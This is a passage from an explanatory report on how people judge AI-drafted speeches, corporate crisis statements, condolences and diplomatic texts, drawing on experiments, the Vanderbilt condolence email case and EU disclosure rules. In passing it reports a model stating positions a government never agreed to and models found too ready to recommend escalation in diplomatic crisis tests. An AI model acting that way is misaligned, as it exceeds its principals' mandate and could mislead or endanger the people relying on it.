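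Even a real loss of trust changes few votes, because most people prefer one candidate by a wide margin. Suppose 1,000 people rate two candidates from 0 to 10 and vote for the one they rate higher. Candidate A leads by 520 votes to 480. Then a newspaper reveals that a chatbot wrote A's speeches, and everybody lowers A's rating by half a point. Only voters who preferred A by less than half a point switch. If there are 30 of them, A loses by 490 to 510. If A had led by 560 to 440, A would still have won after losing those 30 votes. This invented example shows how a penalty could decide a close race even when 97% of voters don't change their vote.

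An effect of that size is hard to detect. To have an 80% chance of finding a three-point change in vote share, a two-group experiment would need about 8,700 participants, more than Jungherr and colleagues had in all three of their studies. Ratings of a party on a scale are more sensitive than votes, so their results rule out a large penalty, but not a smaller one that would matter in a marginal seat.

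The outcome also depends on whether voters think the rival uses AI. If they believe that candidate B uses it too, they may lower both ratings by half a point, and then nobody switches. Allen found signs of AI in every major party in the Senedd, so Welsh voters who object to it would have trouble finding a party to support instead. A candidate who could credibly promise to write every speech alone might gain something, but voters have no good way to check the promise.

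Partisanship can't protect a politician whose rivals belong to the same party. In a primary or a leadership contest, the candidates' positions are often close, so a smaller doubt about character can decide a vote. Party members may also care more than the general public about whether a candidate answers them personally. That may be why Ashton, the New Democratic leadership candidate, apologized so readily for a few AI-written answers on Reddit. Partisanship also offers no protection in local elections without party labels, where voters know little about the candidates and a story about one of them using a chatbot could be most of what they have heard.

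Disapproval can also affect politics without affecting votes. In Jungherr and colleagues' experiments, reading about deceptive uses of AI made people more favourable to strict regulation, including a halt to AI development, but the party that used AI kept its support. An individual politician therefore has little electoral reason to give up AI drafting, even if a legislature full of AI-drafted speeches lowers people's opinion of all politicians.

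## Crisis statements, apologies and condolences

Party loyalty can protect a politician from news reports about AI-written speeches. A company whose product has made people ill or a university office writing to grieving students has no such protection. Their audiences may also include people who have been hurt and want more than a good argument.

### What a crisis statement has to do

In *Crisis Management and Communications*, Coombs advises organizations to deal with public safety first. People near a chemical leak need to know whether to stay indoors before they need to know whose fault it was. The organization must also take a position on its responsibility, which can range from denial through excuses to compensation and a full apology. And it should show concern for anyone harmed.

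Coombs's situational crisis communication theory is mainly about how much responsibility to accept. It starts from the observation that people look for someone or something to blame when bad things happen suddenly. They blame an organization least when it is a victim itself, for instance of an earthquake or a false rumour. They blame it more for an equipment failure, and most for human error or misconduct. Similar past crises or a bad reputation add to the blame. The theory recommends doing more for the victims as the blame increases. A company facing a false rumour can simply deny it, and an apology might make people think the rumour was true.

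AI drafting affects these tasks differently. A warning not to eat a batch of chocolate is right or wrong whoever wrote it. Accepting blame commits the company, so managers and lawyers should decide whether to do it. The danger is that a chatbot changes their decision without anyone noticing. Changing "we are sorry this happened" to "we are sorry we let this happen", for example, could be expensive. Coombs notes that lawyers may try to use even an expression of concern as an admission of guilt, although some US states have laws against this.

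Authorship matters most when the organization expresses concern, because victims want to know whether anyone there cares about them. But organizations were using formulas for this long before chatbots. Coombs recommends templates that lawyers approve in advance and staff complete when a crisis comes. He also reports a warning that expressions of concern can start to seem routine, so that including them helps an organization little but omitting them still hurts it. Apologies have become common too, and Szanton et al. (2025) write that scholars see the early 2000s as the start of an "age of apology". For many organizations, then, the realistic alternative to an AI draft is a template rather than a heartfelt letter.

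### The Chunky Chocolate Company

Ayman Alhammad, Christopher Etheridge and Cameron Piercy tested reactions to AI authorship in an experiment at the University of Kansas. They told 447 journalism and communication students about the fictional Chunky Chocolate Company, whose customers had fallen ill from bars that an employee had tampered with. Each student then read one of six press releases, as Dolan (2025) describes in *Artificial intelligence loses out to humans in credibility during corporate crisis responses*. The release was informational, sympathetic or apologetic, and it named either a spokesperson, Chris Smith, or an AI system as its author. Alhammad had written all six, according to the University of Kansas' *Study finds news releases written by humans more credible than AI content*.

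| Average rating (scale of 1 to 7) | Chris Smith | AI system |
|---|---|---|
| Credibility of the author | 4.40 | 4.11 |
| Credibility of the message | 4.82 | 4.38 |
| Reputation of the company | 4.84 | 4.49 |

All three differences were statistically significant, but each was less than half a point. According to the university's account, students also found the company more trustworthy when a human was the author. But Etheridge told Dolan that the researchers had measured credibility and reputation and hadn't really looked at trust.

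The tone of the release made no significant difference to any of the ratings, although students could tell the three versions apart. This surprised the researchers. One possible reason is that students didn't think the company owed anyone an apology, since being sabotaged by its own employee made it look partly like a victim. The students also hadn't eaten the chocolate, and customers who had been ill might have cared much more about whether the company was sorry.

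The result casts some doubt on the idea that people object to AI mainly because it makes concern look insincere. If that were the main reason, the AI label should have hurt the apology more than the plain notice. Neither Dolan nor the university mentions such a difference, and students did not find the human releases more sympathetic than the AI ones. But each version had only about 75 readers, so the experiment could have missed a modest difference.

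The experiment is also weak evidence about spokespeople who use AI, because the AI system took Chris Smith's place and left no named person to answer for the release. Piercy thinks this matters, since the public "can't hang responsibility on a machine". A real company would normally issue an AI-drafted release under a spokesperson's name, so readers would have someone to hold responsible, and the penalty for admitting to AI help could well be smaller. The penalty may also have been larger in the experiment because the participants were students training to write press releases, who have reason to dislike a machine that writes them.

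### Warm and competent apologies

Lim, Hong and Schneider (2025), in *How warm-versus competent-toned AI apologies affect trust and forgiveness*, studied only corporate apologies. They divided 464 participants among six versions of an apology, which varied by author (an AI system, a human or unstated) and tone (warm or competent). A warm apology stresses care for the people affected, while a competent one stresses the company's ability to put things right. The researchers expected people to assume, roughly, that machines are capable but unfeeling, and wanted to know whether a warm tone could overcome that assumption.

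Participants found the human apologies more sincere and reacted to the AI ones with more negative emotion. Warmth made the human apologies work better and reduced the harm from AI authorship. Lim and colleagues report the effects on trust and forgiveness as indirect, meaning that they ran through these emotions and through perceived sincerity. Researchers calculate such an effect by multiplying its two steps:

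indirect effect on forgiveness = (effect of authorship on sincerity) × (link between sincerity and forgiveness)

Suppose that AI authorship lowers perceived sincerity by 0.5 points, and that people who find an apology one point more sincere are 0.6 points more forgiving. The indirect effect of AI authorship is then a 0.3-point drop in forgiveness. The evidence for the first step is solid because the researchers assigned authorship at random. The evidence for the second is weaker because they didn't assign perceived sincerity, and people already inclined to forgive a company may rate its apology as more sincere for that reason.

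The finding about warmth seems to conflict with the Kansas experiment, where tone made no difference, but the two studies varied different things. In the Kansas releases the company informed, sympathized or apologized, while in the warmth study it always apologized and only the manner changed. Manner may matter more once people have accepted that an apology is due.

A press office could take this as advice to ask the chatbot for a warmer draft, and that would probably work at first. But a company that regrets nothing can do the same, so warm wording will become weaker evidence of regret as more companies ask for it. Victims may then give more weight to things that are hard to fake, such as compensation or a senior manager who comes in person to answer their questions.

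### A manager's congratulations

Unlike these two experiments, a survey of 1,158 American professionals by Peter Cardon and Anthony Coman varied how much a person used AI. Dolan (2025) describes it in *Managers who use AI to write emails seen as less sincere*. Participants read an email congratulating a team on reaching its goals and imagined that either they or their supervisor had sent it. In some versions, AI had made only light edits. In others, it had written most of the email from a short prompt, which only some participants saw. The researchers highlighted the passages that AI had written or edited, according to USC Marshall's *AI-Assisted Emails May Put Trustworthiness at Risk in Workplace Communications*.

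The table combines Dolan's figures with those in the University of Florida's *Is writing with AI at work undermining your credibility?* and covers only emails from a supervisor.

| Participants who agreed that | Light AI help | Heavy AI help |
|---|---|---|
| The supervisor was sincere | 83% | 40% to 52% |
| The message was professional | 95% | 69% to 73% |
| The supervisor was the author | 93% | 25% (prompt not shown) |

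Heavy AI help roughly halved the share of people who thought the supervisor was sincere. Participants still rated the heavily assisted emails as no less effective, and most were comfortable with a supervisor using AI this way. An employee can accept that busy managers use chatbots and still give less weight to their praise. Others were less comfortable, and Cardon told Dolan that the indignation in many of the comments had been the biggest surprise.

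People judged themselves more gently than they judged a supervisor. The amount of AI help changed their opinion of a supervisor's use a lot, but barely affected their opinion of their own. In the USC Marshall article, Cardon attributes this to people assuming that they would read their own draft carefully and make sure it sounded like them, but that a manager wouldn't bother. A communications director who has spent an hour correcting an AI draft of a crisis statement can therefore misjudge how it will be received, because readers don't know about that work and may imagine someone just pressing a button.

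Many participants said AI was more acceptable for factual updates and reminders than for praise or support. The experiment didn't test this, since every email was a congratulation. According to USC Marshall, workers in Cardon's other research also tolerated routine AI-written messages but judged AI use more harshly in performance reviews and sympathy emails. In the British studies, people similarly minded AI most for love letters, apologies and wedding vows.

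Coman and Cardon's earlier survey, *Perceptions of Professionalism and Authenticity in AI-Assisted Writing*, looks more favourable to AI. They showed 887 working adults three types of AI-generated message, and participants generally viewed them favourably whether or not the researchers disclosed the use of AI. The results may differ because the earlier survey concentrated on the messages, while the later one also asked about the sender. For an organization in a crisis, what people think of the sender usually matters more, because people rarely doubt that an organization can produce a well-written statement.

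### A note in small print

On 13 February 2023 a gunman killed three students and wounded five others at Michigan State University. Three days later the equity, diversity and inclusion office at Peabody College, Vanderbilt University's college of education in Tennessee, emailed its community about the shooting. Two of the office's deans, Nicole Joseph and Hasina Mohyuddin, signed the email with a graduate assistant, Chenxi Zhu.

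Most of the email was about building an inclusive campus. Near the end, a line in small print described it as a "paraphrase from OpenAI's ChatGPT AI language model, personal communication, February 15, 2023", according to the Los Angeles Times' *After Michigan shooting, one university used ChatGPT to offer help to students* (2023).

The student newspaper reported the note, which drew an angry reaction. Laith Kayat, a final-year student whose sister attended Michigan State, called the use of ChatGPT "disgusting". He saw a "sick and twisted irony" in having a computer write about community because "you can't be bothered to reflect on it yourself", according to CBS News' *Vanderbilt apologizes for ChatGPT-generated letter on Michigan State shooting*. HuffPost contrasted the email's "antiseptic tone" with a sincere statement that another administrator, G.L. Black, had issued a day earlier.

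Joseph apologized on 17 February. She stood by the email's message of inclusivity but called the use of ChatGPT poor judgement. She wrote that using it to speak for the community "in a time of sorrow" contradicted the college's values. Bill Oliver later made a similar defence of content in New Brunswick, but he did not accept, as Joseph did, that some messages should not come from a chatbot even if the sender means every word.

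The next day Camilla Benbow, the dean of Peabody College, announced that Joseph and Mohyuddin would step back from their positions while her office reviewed the incident. She apologized to "all those who deserved better from us", The Vanderbilt Hustler (2023) reported. Both deans returned on 11 April, a little over seven weeks later. The Vanderbilt Hustler (2023) reported that Benbow gave no details of the review but was confident that the college had addressed the problem. One student told the newspaper that the email had been a careless mistake and that further suspension would serve no purpose.

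The office disclosed the AI use itself, although the case is often told as one of a university being caught. Coombs reports consistent evidence that a crisis does less damage when the organization is the first to reveal it, and in the CDC experiment people thought worse of the agency when journalists had revealed its AI use. Disclosing first didn't help here. The note read like a citation the college would expect from a student. It didn't explain why the office had used a chatbot to write about a shooting, or what the three people who signed the email had contributed.

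The word "paraphrase" suggests that somebody at the office may have reworded the chatbot's text, but much of the coverage described the email simply as written or generated by ChatGPT. Readers of news headlines similarly assume that an AI label means full automation. Even so, a fuller note might not have prevented the criticism. Kayat complained that the office hadn't done its own reflecting, and saying that someone had edited the text would not have answered that complaint.

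Without the note, Vanderbilt's students might have just found the email bland and deleted it. Almost two years later, Zhu and Molnar's participants still hardly ever suspected AI when nobody mentioned it. Even apart from the AI, the email was a poor message of condolence, because it had little to offer someone worried about a sister at Michigan State. It had also skipped the college's usual layers of review, which Benbow said was part of the problem. So it's unclear from this case how much of the anger was about the chatbot and how much was about the message. The case also dates from less than three months after ChatGPT's release, when hardly anyone had settled views on its use.

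### When an hour is too long

The first statement in an emergency is mostly meant to keep people safe. Coombs recommends responding within an hour, checking every fact and making sure all spokespeople give the same information. Slow or wrong instructions can lead to injuries or deaths. Few people waiting to hear whether to evacuate will care who wrote the statement, and a chatbot could turn one set of checked facts into a text message, a web page and notes for a press conference in a few minutes.

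Preparing a message in advance can save more time than drafting it with AI. On 13 January 2018, Hawaii's emergency agency mistakenly warned people by phone that a ballistic missile was on its way. It took 38 minutes to send a correction to their phones, partly because nobody had prepared one. A template would have been faster than a person or a chatbot starting from nothing, and officials could have checked it calmly beforehand. AI drafting is more useful for events nobody planned for, but its mistakes are also hardest to catch then.

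Small mistakes in a crisis statement can be dangerous. If bacteria get into a town's water, officials usually tell residents to boil it. If the problem is nitrate, which can come from fertilizer, boiling makes the water worse because it concentrates the nitrate. A chatbot trained on many boil-water notices could write a fluent notice with the wrong advice. Someone who knows the subject has to read the draft before it goes out, within the hour Coombs allows.

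The CDC experiment is the disclosure experiment closest to this kind of message. People who saw an AI notice gave slightly fewer correct answers, which would matter more in an evacuation than liking the sender slightly less. But nobody had to act on the CDC's posts immediately. People in danger might ignore the notice or hesitate because of it.

Translation is probably the strongest argument for AI in emergencies, since people who read little English may otherwise get no translation at all. In April 2025 the US National Weather Service stopped its automatic translations for several weeks because its contract with an AI translation company had lapsed.

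A rough calculation with invented numbers shows how the benefit of AI translation could outweigh a loss of trust. Suppose a town of 10,000 people has to stop drinking its water, and 1,500 of them can't read English. If an AI label led 2% of the English readers to ignore the warning, 170 people would ignore it. If an AI translation reached half of the others, 750 more people would be warned. A mistranslated instruction could reverse the result. A town that knows which languages its residents speak can reduce that risk by having people translate the most likely warnings beforehand.

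AI translation is less suited to apologies than to warnings. Glikson and Asscher, in *AI-mediated apology in a multilingual work context*, point out that people may find an emotional message less authentic if they know the sender used AI to communicate it. A manager who has to apologize to Vietnamese-speaking families could write the apology in English, have AI translate it and ask a Vietnamese speaker to check the result. Sending both versions would let the families see the manager's own words.

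## Diplomacy

In November 2025 a 28-point American plan for ending the war in Ukraine became public, and an argument broke out over who had written it. Journalists noticed that some of its English phrases read like literal translations from Russian. Several US senators said that the secretary of state, Marco Rubio, had described it to them as a Russian proposal. Rubio then insisted publicly that the United States had written it, with input from Russia and Ukraine. Authorship mattered even though the text was the same, because a plan from Washington would show what the Americans might press Ukraine to accept, while one from Moscow would show only what Russia wanted.

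Governments look for evidence of each other's sincerity because they can't see each other's intentions, and a government that plans to break a promise has every reason to sound sincere. AI drafting matters here if it removes evidence that readers were using. But committees write most diplomatic texts, so there is often little evidence about an individual author to remove.

### Signals and indices

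In *The Logic of Images in International Relations* (1970), the political scientist Robert Jervis divided the evidence governments use to judge one another into signals and indices. A signal gets its meaning from a shared understanding, as when a government recalls its ambassador to show displeasure. The sender controls it, so honest and deceitful governments can send the same signal. An index is behaviour that observers believe is hard to fake and reflects the sender's real abilities or intentions. For example, a successful missile test is an index that the missile works. Jervis warned that senders can learn to manipulate indices too.

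The words of a message are signals, but the way somebody chose them can be an index, meaning evidence about the sender that is hard to fake. A rambling, emotional letter may suggest that a leader wrote it alone and meant it. Since a chatbot can produce such a letter on request, the style is now weaker evidence of either.

James Fearon's article *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (1997) explains that a signal is believable when a bluffing government would be unwilling to send it. A government can sink costs, for instance by mobilizing troops, which is expensive whatever happens next. It can also tie its hands, as when a leader makes a public threat and would be humiliated at home by backing down. AI makes a threat easier to write, but it barely changes the expense of mobilizing or the humiliation of backing down, and the credibility of threats never depended on how hard they were to write.

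Todd Hall and Keren Yarhi-Milo argue in *The Personal Touch* (2012) that leaders rely on their own impressions of each other as well as on costly signals, and especially trust signs of emotion that seem hard to control. These impressions influence policy whether or not they are accurate. After meeting Hitler in September 1938, Neville Chamberlain wrote to his sister that Hitler seemed "a man who could be relied upon when he had given his word". Ronald Reagan's impressions of Mikhail Gorbachev served him much better.

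### A note, a letter and a negotiating table

An embassy's routine note to a foreign ministry is in the third person, opens and closes with fixed compliments, and usually has no personal signature. The ministry reads it for the position it states and for any departure from the usual formula. The ministry learns nothing about the character of whoever typed it and doesn't expect to, so AI drafting removes no information about the author.

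AI drafting may make it harder for foreign readers to tell how carefully an official text was reviewed. Many people review official texts, and the US State Department has formal review rules for its employees' public communications. If several offices review a phrase and keep it, foreign readers can assume that those offices accepted it. They can assume less if each office only skimmed a fluent AI draft. In a study by Röttger and colleagues, writers seldom edited their AI drafts.

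When one leader writes personally to another, the recipient draws conclusions from who seems to have written the letter. On 26 October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, Nikita Khrushchev sent John F. Kennedy a long, emotional letter suggesting that the Soviet Union could remove its missiles if the United States promised not to invade Cuba. The next day, a stiffer letter in his name added a demand that the United States remove its missiles from Turkey. Some of Kennedy's advisers concluded that Khrushchev had written the first letter and that hardliners had forced the second on him. Kennedy's formal reply responded to the terms of the first. Soviet records opened decades later indicate that Khrushchev was responsible for both letters.

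The advisers treated the style of the two letters as evidence, and it misled them. If the letters arrived today, the advisers would also have to consider whether an aide had given a chatbot different instructions for each. That would further weaken an inference that was already poor. Obvious personal effort does not guarantee results either. In April 1981 Reagan, recovering from a gunshot wound, wrote to Leonid Brezhnev by hand, and Brezhnev replied coldly.

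Everyone in a negotiation assumes that officials at home wrote the ambassador's opening statement, so it matters little whether those officials used AI. An ambassador who answers an unexpected proposal at once probably has instructions on the point, while one who asks for a break probably doesn't. If AI supplied answers during the session, through an earpiece or a screen, the other side would lose this clue. The ambassador might also state a position that the government had never agreed to, as GPT-4 Turbo did when it answered questions that British panellists had avoided.

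### How diplomats use AI now

Diplomats began using chatbots almost as soon as the tools appeared. The public affairs section of the US embassy in Guinea adopted ChatGPT in February 2023 and used it for speeches and press guidance, according to Diplomatic Diary's *How to Use Artificial Intelligence in Diplomacy* (2023). That same month Akylbek Japarov, then Kyrgyzstan's prime minister, admitted after a speech at a forum in Almaty that AI had written much of it. Nathaniel Fick, then the US ambassador for cyberspace, had ChatGPT write talking points for a meeting and found them "close enough to be scary" to the ones from his department. Slunkin's *AI-Powered Diplomacy* (2025), a report for Harvard's Belfer Center, recounts the last two examples and says that diplomats now use AI daily for speeches and briefings, and also to draft bilateral agreements.

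Fick's comparison suggests that AI can replace standard talking points without much loss, but it may reflect the quality of the department's talking points as much as the quality of ChatGPT's writing.

The US State Department, whose staff produced an average of 6,300 cables a day in 2023, has its own chatbot, StateChat. It had reached 62,000 employees by mid-2026, according to *How the State Department Is Putting Generative AI to Work*, published by the Technology Modernization Fund, a government fund that helped pay for the chatbot. Users report saving two hours a week each, and the fund puts the saving "across top use cases" at 20,000 hours a week. If all 62,000 employees saved two hours, the total would be 124,000, so either many of them seldom use StateChat or its main uses account for a small part of the saving.

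StateChat handles sensitive but not classified information, according to Nextgov's *State department releases playbook for generative AI* (2026), which rules out its use for many of the most delicate messages. *Leading from the Edge*, Kruchoski's article in the May–June 2026 issue of *The Foreign Service Journal*, the magazine of the American diplomats' association, describes an officer who used three AI systems to analyse reactions to a major speech, summarize cables and draft recommendations. The work took an afternoon instead of several days. Kruchoski, a former State Department official who is now a consultant, adds that the tools diplomats are building for themselves are "not for high-stakes use".

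Other practitioners would limit AI in roughly the same way. Siddiqui, a serving officer, would give AI templates and cable formats but leave negotiation and strategic judgement to people (*AI Should Assist Not Replace US Diplomats*). At USAID, the American aid agency, communications staff shared 82 ChatGPT accounts in a four-month pilot before the government dismantled the agency. The pilot's organizers, Avdiu and Swain, recommend in *US(AI)D* that sensitive messages and "anything with reputational risk" remain human only. These recommendations come from experience and caution, since nobody in the pilot measured how foreign audiences reacted.

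Other foreign ministries are moving in the same direction. South Korea's foreign ministry began the second phase of its AI project in March 2026 (Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Ministry of Foreign Affairs Holds Kick-off Meeting for Phase 2*, 2026). The Philippine diplomatic academy has adopted a policy that AI should complement human judgement, not replace it (Philippine Department of Foreign Affairs, *FSI Launches Policies and Guidelines on AI Use*). An officer can't tell from so general a rule whether a chatbot may draft a protest note.

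Since 2024, Ukraine's foreign ministry has used an AI-generated spokeswoman, Victoria Shi, to present its consular announcements. The ministry said that people would write and check her words, which reverses the usual arrangement of AI drafting text for a person to deliver. In Goffman's terms, the machine is the animator and officials are the authors.

In November 2026, Kirill Dmitriev, a Kremlin envoy, told a conference in Moscow that a negotiator can ask AI what a diplomatic agreement might look like, then ask how to make it better reflect Russia's position and concerns. The Russian news site APN, which printed his remarks, found it unclear which model he meant, because he had earlier described talking about Russia with the American chatbot Grok. The Ukrainian broadcaster 24 Kanal reported that he was using AI on a peace deal with Ukraine, but he doesn't mention one in the remarks it quotes.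 If an envoy entered a real negotiating position into a foreign company's chatbot, the company might be able to read it.

Some diplomats find AI-written speeches dull. In *Leveraging AI in Public Diplomacy*, Manor (2025) reports that one diplomat who read an AI-generated address to the UN Human Rights Council said that "no one would remember this address five minutes after it was given". Models have improved a lot since then, and many human-written addresses to the council are just as forgettable.

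fp21's *Should Diplomats Trust AI?*, a reply to the Belfer report, makes a more serious criticism. Its author, who sits on the *Journal*'s editorial board, is wary of using AI for any task where the user can't check the answer, and fears that the department will sideline the experts who could check it. The article cites a 2024 review in which people working with AI did worse, on average, than whichever of the two did better alone. However, the same review found that such teams did poorly at making decisions and well at creating content, so it is a stronger argument against using AI to choose a policy than against using it to draft a note about one.

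### An apology from a future Russian president

Research on apologies between states offers a human baseline. In September 2022, Michaela Mattes and Jessica Weeks (2025) asked 4,955 Americans to imagine that the war in Ukraine had ended in a negotiated peace. In the scenario, a new Russian president, Andrei Petrov, speaks at an international summit in 2030. Some participants read that he apologized for the invasion, acknowledging the harm and expressing remorse, while others read that he neither apologized for the invasion nor commented on it. The researchers also varied whether Russia had become a democracy.

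| Americans with a favourable view of Russia | Russia not a democracy | Russia a democracy |
|---|---|---|
| No apology | 23.6% | 51.7% |
| Apology | 67.1% | 82.4% |

The apology also raised support for cooperating with Russia by 15 to 18 percentage points and willingness to buy Russian products by 23 to 24 points. It did not make Russia seem weak. A second experiment, with 2,852 people in 2024, included a version in which Petrov talked about something else, and the apology still improved Russia's image.

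Participants weren't told who had drafted Petrov's speech, so the experiment doesn't test whether authorship matters. The researchers argue that an apology reassures other countries partly because it has drawbacks for the state making it. The state loses face, its leader risks anger at home, and later leaders find it harder to justify similar aggression. Those drawbacks are the same whoever writes the speech. But an apology also suggests that the state has better moral values, and observers might doubt this if they learned that a chatbot had written it.

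When Ukraine rejected an apology from an undemocratic Russia, a strong hint that the apology was inadequate or insincere, 61.2% of participants still viewed Russia favourably, compared with 74.6% when Ukraine accepted it. About three-quarters of the gain from apologising remained after the rejection. If news of AI drafting did as much damage as a rejection, most of the gain would remain. But the experiment did not test the effect of AI drafting, and its participants were ordinary Americans judging an imaginary event.

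Petrov was also apologizing for a war he hadn't started, so his personal feelings matter less than those of a company director who apologizes for a decision. Where a leader's feelings do matter, a gesture can express them better than a text. Willy Brandt knelt silently at the memorial to the Warsaw Ghetto in 1970, and later said he had done what people do when words fail.

### Wording that nobody meant

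Diplomats read small differences in wording as deliberate. In *Diplomacy in the Age of AI Agents*, Pérez-Hernández, a diplomat, explains that "took note of" is neutral, "welcomed" implies endorsement and "condemned" is the strongest rebuke. A chatbot that varies its vocabulary to avoid repetition could replace "took note of" with "welcomed" and imply endorsement by accident. Pérez-Hernández expects AI to learn these conventions, and a ministry can enforce them with a list of approved phrases, but somebody has to notice when a draft departs from the list. Avdiu and Swain worry that junior staff who no longer draft routine texts won't learn how to judge them.

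In December 2015, the final draft of the Paris climate agreement mistakenly said that developed countries "shall" take the lead with economy-wide emission targets, where the American delegation had expected "should". The stronger word implied a legal obligation, which could have forced President Obama to seek approval from a hostile Senate. The Americans objected, and officials changed the word as a technical correction minutes before the agreement passed. An AI system told to make a treaty's language consistent could easily introduce the same error.

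Accidental changes in wording also make deliberate signals harder to recognize. Suppose, using invented numbers, that an embassy sends 1,000 notes that would normally include a friendly phrase, 50 of them after its government's policy has hardened. Officials deliberately drop the phrase from 40 of those 50. If careful human drafters accidentally omit it from 1% of the other 950, about 10 more notes lack it, and a missing phrase reflects a harder policy about 80% of the time. If AI drafts omit it from 10% of the 950 and nobody restores it, 95 more notes lack it, and the figure falls to about 30%. A recipient could then panic over an accident or ignore a real warning.

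RSIS (2025), a Singapore research school, describes tools that look for shifts in rhetoric and tone during negotiations. If a ministry updated its chatbot, the writing style of all its embassies might change in the same week, and another country's software could report this as a change of policy. No such incident seems to have become public.

### Both sides using AI

Pérez-Hernández warns that if every delegation uses similar tools, their framing and language could converge, and negotiations would lose some of the variety of views that makes them productive. Similar models could also lead both sides to miss the same ambiguous clause until they disagree about what it means. A delegation might also predict its opponent's draft by giving the same model the opponent's likely request. However, two sides that start from similar language have less wording to argue about.

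Using different models also carries risks. The fp21 article cites the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, which tested leading models on 400 diplomatic crisis scenarios and found them too ready to escalate. Chinese models also tended to escalate, particularly against Western countries. These tests examined what the models recommended, not how they worded messages that officials had already agreed on. The evidence on wording is mixed, as AI made British writers sound more extreme and confident but less angry. Diplomatic notes drafted with AI might therefore be firmer and more polite, which is roughly how diplomats already try to sound.

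### Blaming the machine

A government that regrets a message may want to blame the AI, as officials have long blamed interpreters and junior staff, but international law gives it limited room to do so. In 1919 Norway's foreign minister, Nils Claus Ihlen, told a Danish diplomat that Norway would make no difficulties over Denmark's claim to Greenland. In 1933 the Permanent Court of International Justice ruled that the reply bound Norway. A minister's written assurance would probably bind the state just as much if software had suggested the sentence.

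The political damage could come well before any court case. In Fearon's account, a public threat is believable because backing down is expensive, and a good excuse makes it cheaper. Suppose a government is bluffing. It gains 10 if the other side gives way and loses 20 if it has to back down, and each is equally likely:

expected result = 0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 20 = −5

The bluff isn't worth trying if the government has to stand by its threat. If it can blame a chatbot and lose only 5, the expected result becomes 0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 5 = 2.5, and bluffing becomes worthwhile. Other governments would then have less reason to believe threats and promises, including sincere ones. A ministry that wants to be believed therefore has an interest in taking responsibility for every text it sends, however it produced the draft. Pérez-Hernández makes a similar point about cables, noting that diplomats put their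 names on them and that institutions need to state who is responsible when AI-assisted analysis turns out to be wrong.

### What small delegations gain

If a small country doesn't use AI to draft a statement, it may not make one at all. The UN General Assembly has six main committees, and a mission with three diplomats can't follow them all. Pérez-Hernández, who is enthusiastic about the technology, estimates that three people with well-configured AI agents could do work that used to require fifteen. This hasn't been measured, but even half that gain would let a small mission comment on drafts it now never reads.

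Singapore's foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, has built an AI tool he calls a "second brain", which can draft briefs and speeches. Junior diplomats have traditionally done this work, according to Business Standard. Singapore has a capable foreign service and could manage without the tool. A Pacific island state with a handful of diplomats has more to gain from one, but would also depend more on a foreign company to run the model and protect what its diplomats typed.

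Large delegations will use AI too, so the gap between them and small missions may not close. But small missions may still benefit more, since the first few capable assistants probably help more than the fiftieth. Other states already assume that a small mission borrows some of its language from allies or regional groups, so using a chatbot to draft a text makes it only slightly less authentic, provided that somebody at the mission decides what the country wants.

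### The missing experiment

No published experiment appears to have varied whether people believe that AI wrote a diplomatic message. This section's claims about how governments would react are therefore inferences from theory, history and experiments in other settings. Diplomats may react less strongly than the people who judged emails and condolence messages in those experiments, because diplomats expect officials to draft everything. Or they may react more strongly, because they look harder for hidden meaning.

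A useful test would have each participant read a routine note, a leader's letter or a negotiating statement, and vary only what they were told about its author. One group would be told that the leader or ambassador wrote it, another that staff did, a third that AI drafted it and the sender approved it, and a fourth nothing. Participants would then estimate how likely the state was to keep its word, which matters more to a foreign ministry than whether the sender seemed warm. The most important comparison is between staff and AI, since few leaders write alone. If the theory is right, that difference should be largest for the letter and close to zero for the note.

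A second task could test whether people ignore small changes in wording when told that AI is used to draft diplomatic notes. Participants would read two notes from the same embassy, the later one without a customary phrase, and judge whether the omission was deliberate. Half of them would be told that the embassy drafts with AI.

Finding enough diplomats would be the hard part. With a baseline like the 67% in the apology experiment, detecting a five-point difference between two groups would take about 1,400 people in each. That is feasible with the public but not with diplomats. A study with 100 diplomats per group could reliably detect only differences of about 19 points or more. It might still be worth running, because diplomats, unlike the public, interpret phrases such as "took note of" as part of their job.

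## Disclosure rules and the incentive to stay silent

Most rules on disclosing AI help in politics are only advice, and a politician who follows them can lose trust that a colleague who stays silent keeps. The main exception is the European Union's AI Act, which has required labels on some AI-written texts since August 2026. But the Act doesn't require a label if a person has properly reviewed the text and someone takes responsibility for publishing it.

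### Advice to parliaments and officials

The most specific advice comes from the Inter-Parliamentary Union (IPU), which released its guidelines on AI in December 2024. *Ethical principles*, which is part of those guidelines, recommends that parliaments label AI-assisted documents and specify the tool and version (IPU, 2024). Knowing the version could help staff trace an error to a particular model, but it would not help a listener work out how much of the text the model wrote.

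The summary for members in the IPU's *Guidelines for AI in Parliaments* lists "supporting transparent communication about AI use" among an MP's responsibilities. A separate IPU checklist for parliaments includes setting rules for disclosing AI use in legislative processes. The IPU has no power to enforce either.

Few parliaments seem to have gone further. The IPU keeps a list of guidance that parliaments have adopted, and much of it is for staff, such as the Canadian House of Commons' guidelines for employees. Britain's Parliament has guidance for members, but it is listed as "a source of advice" for those who want to use AI safely. No parliament appears to require its members to tell the public when AI helped with a speech. In many countries courts and regulators can't punish members for what they say in the chamber, so a binding rule would probably have to come from the parliament itself.

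British officials have firmer instructions, though these too are only recommendations. Suvanto and colleagues quote a 2024 framework that told government employees to "clearly signpost" when they had used generative AI to create content and to label it where possible. A broader AI Playbook replaced the framework in 2025. The advice seems to have had little effect on the written statements officials draft for ministers, since none of those Suvanto and colleagues flagged disclosed any AI use.

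American states have passed binding disclosure rules, but these generally don't cover the speeches politicians deliver. California's SB 896, a 2024 law, covers state agencies that use generative AI to communicate directly with people about government services and benefits. Such a letter or email must begin with a notice that AI generated it, and must explain how to reach a human employee. The law doesn't apply to a state senator who has a chatbot write a floor speech. More than twenty states also regulate AI in election campaigns, but those laws mainly target fabricated images, audio and video, so a candidate can usually read out an AI-written speech without a notice.

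Another California law, on messages from clinics to patients, waives the notice if a licensed health professional has read and reviewed the text. The European Union has a similar exception for politics.

### What Article 50(4) requires

Article 50(4) of the AI Act requires deployers to disclose that AI generated or manipulated a text if they publish it to inform the public on matters of public interest. A deployer is anyone who uses an AI system professionally. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) interpret the article's terms, but only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what they mean.

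Politics and public services count as matters of public interest, and a text can inform the public by communicating opinions as well as facts, so a minister's newspaper article would qualify. A text is published when it is made available to a fairly large and indefinite number of readers. This excludes private correspondence, even for professional purposes, so a reply to a constituent, a letter of condolence or a confidential diplomatic note would need no label. The rule therefore does not cover some of the personal messages in which people seem to mind AI most.

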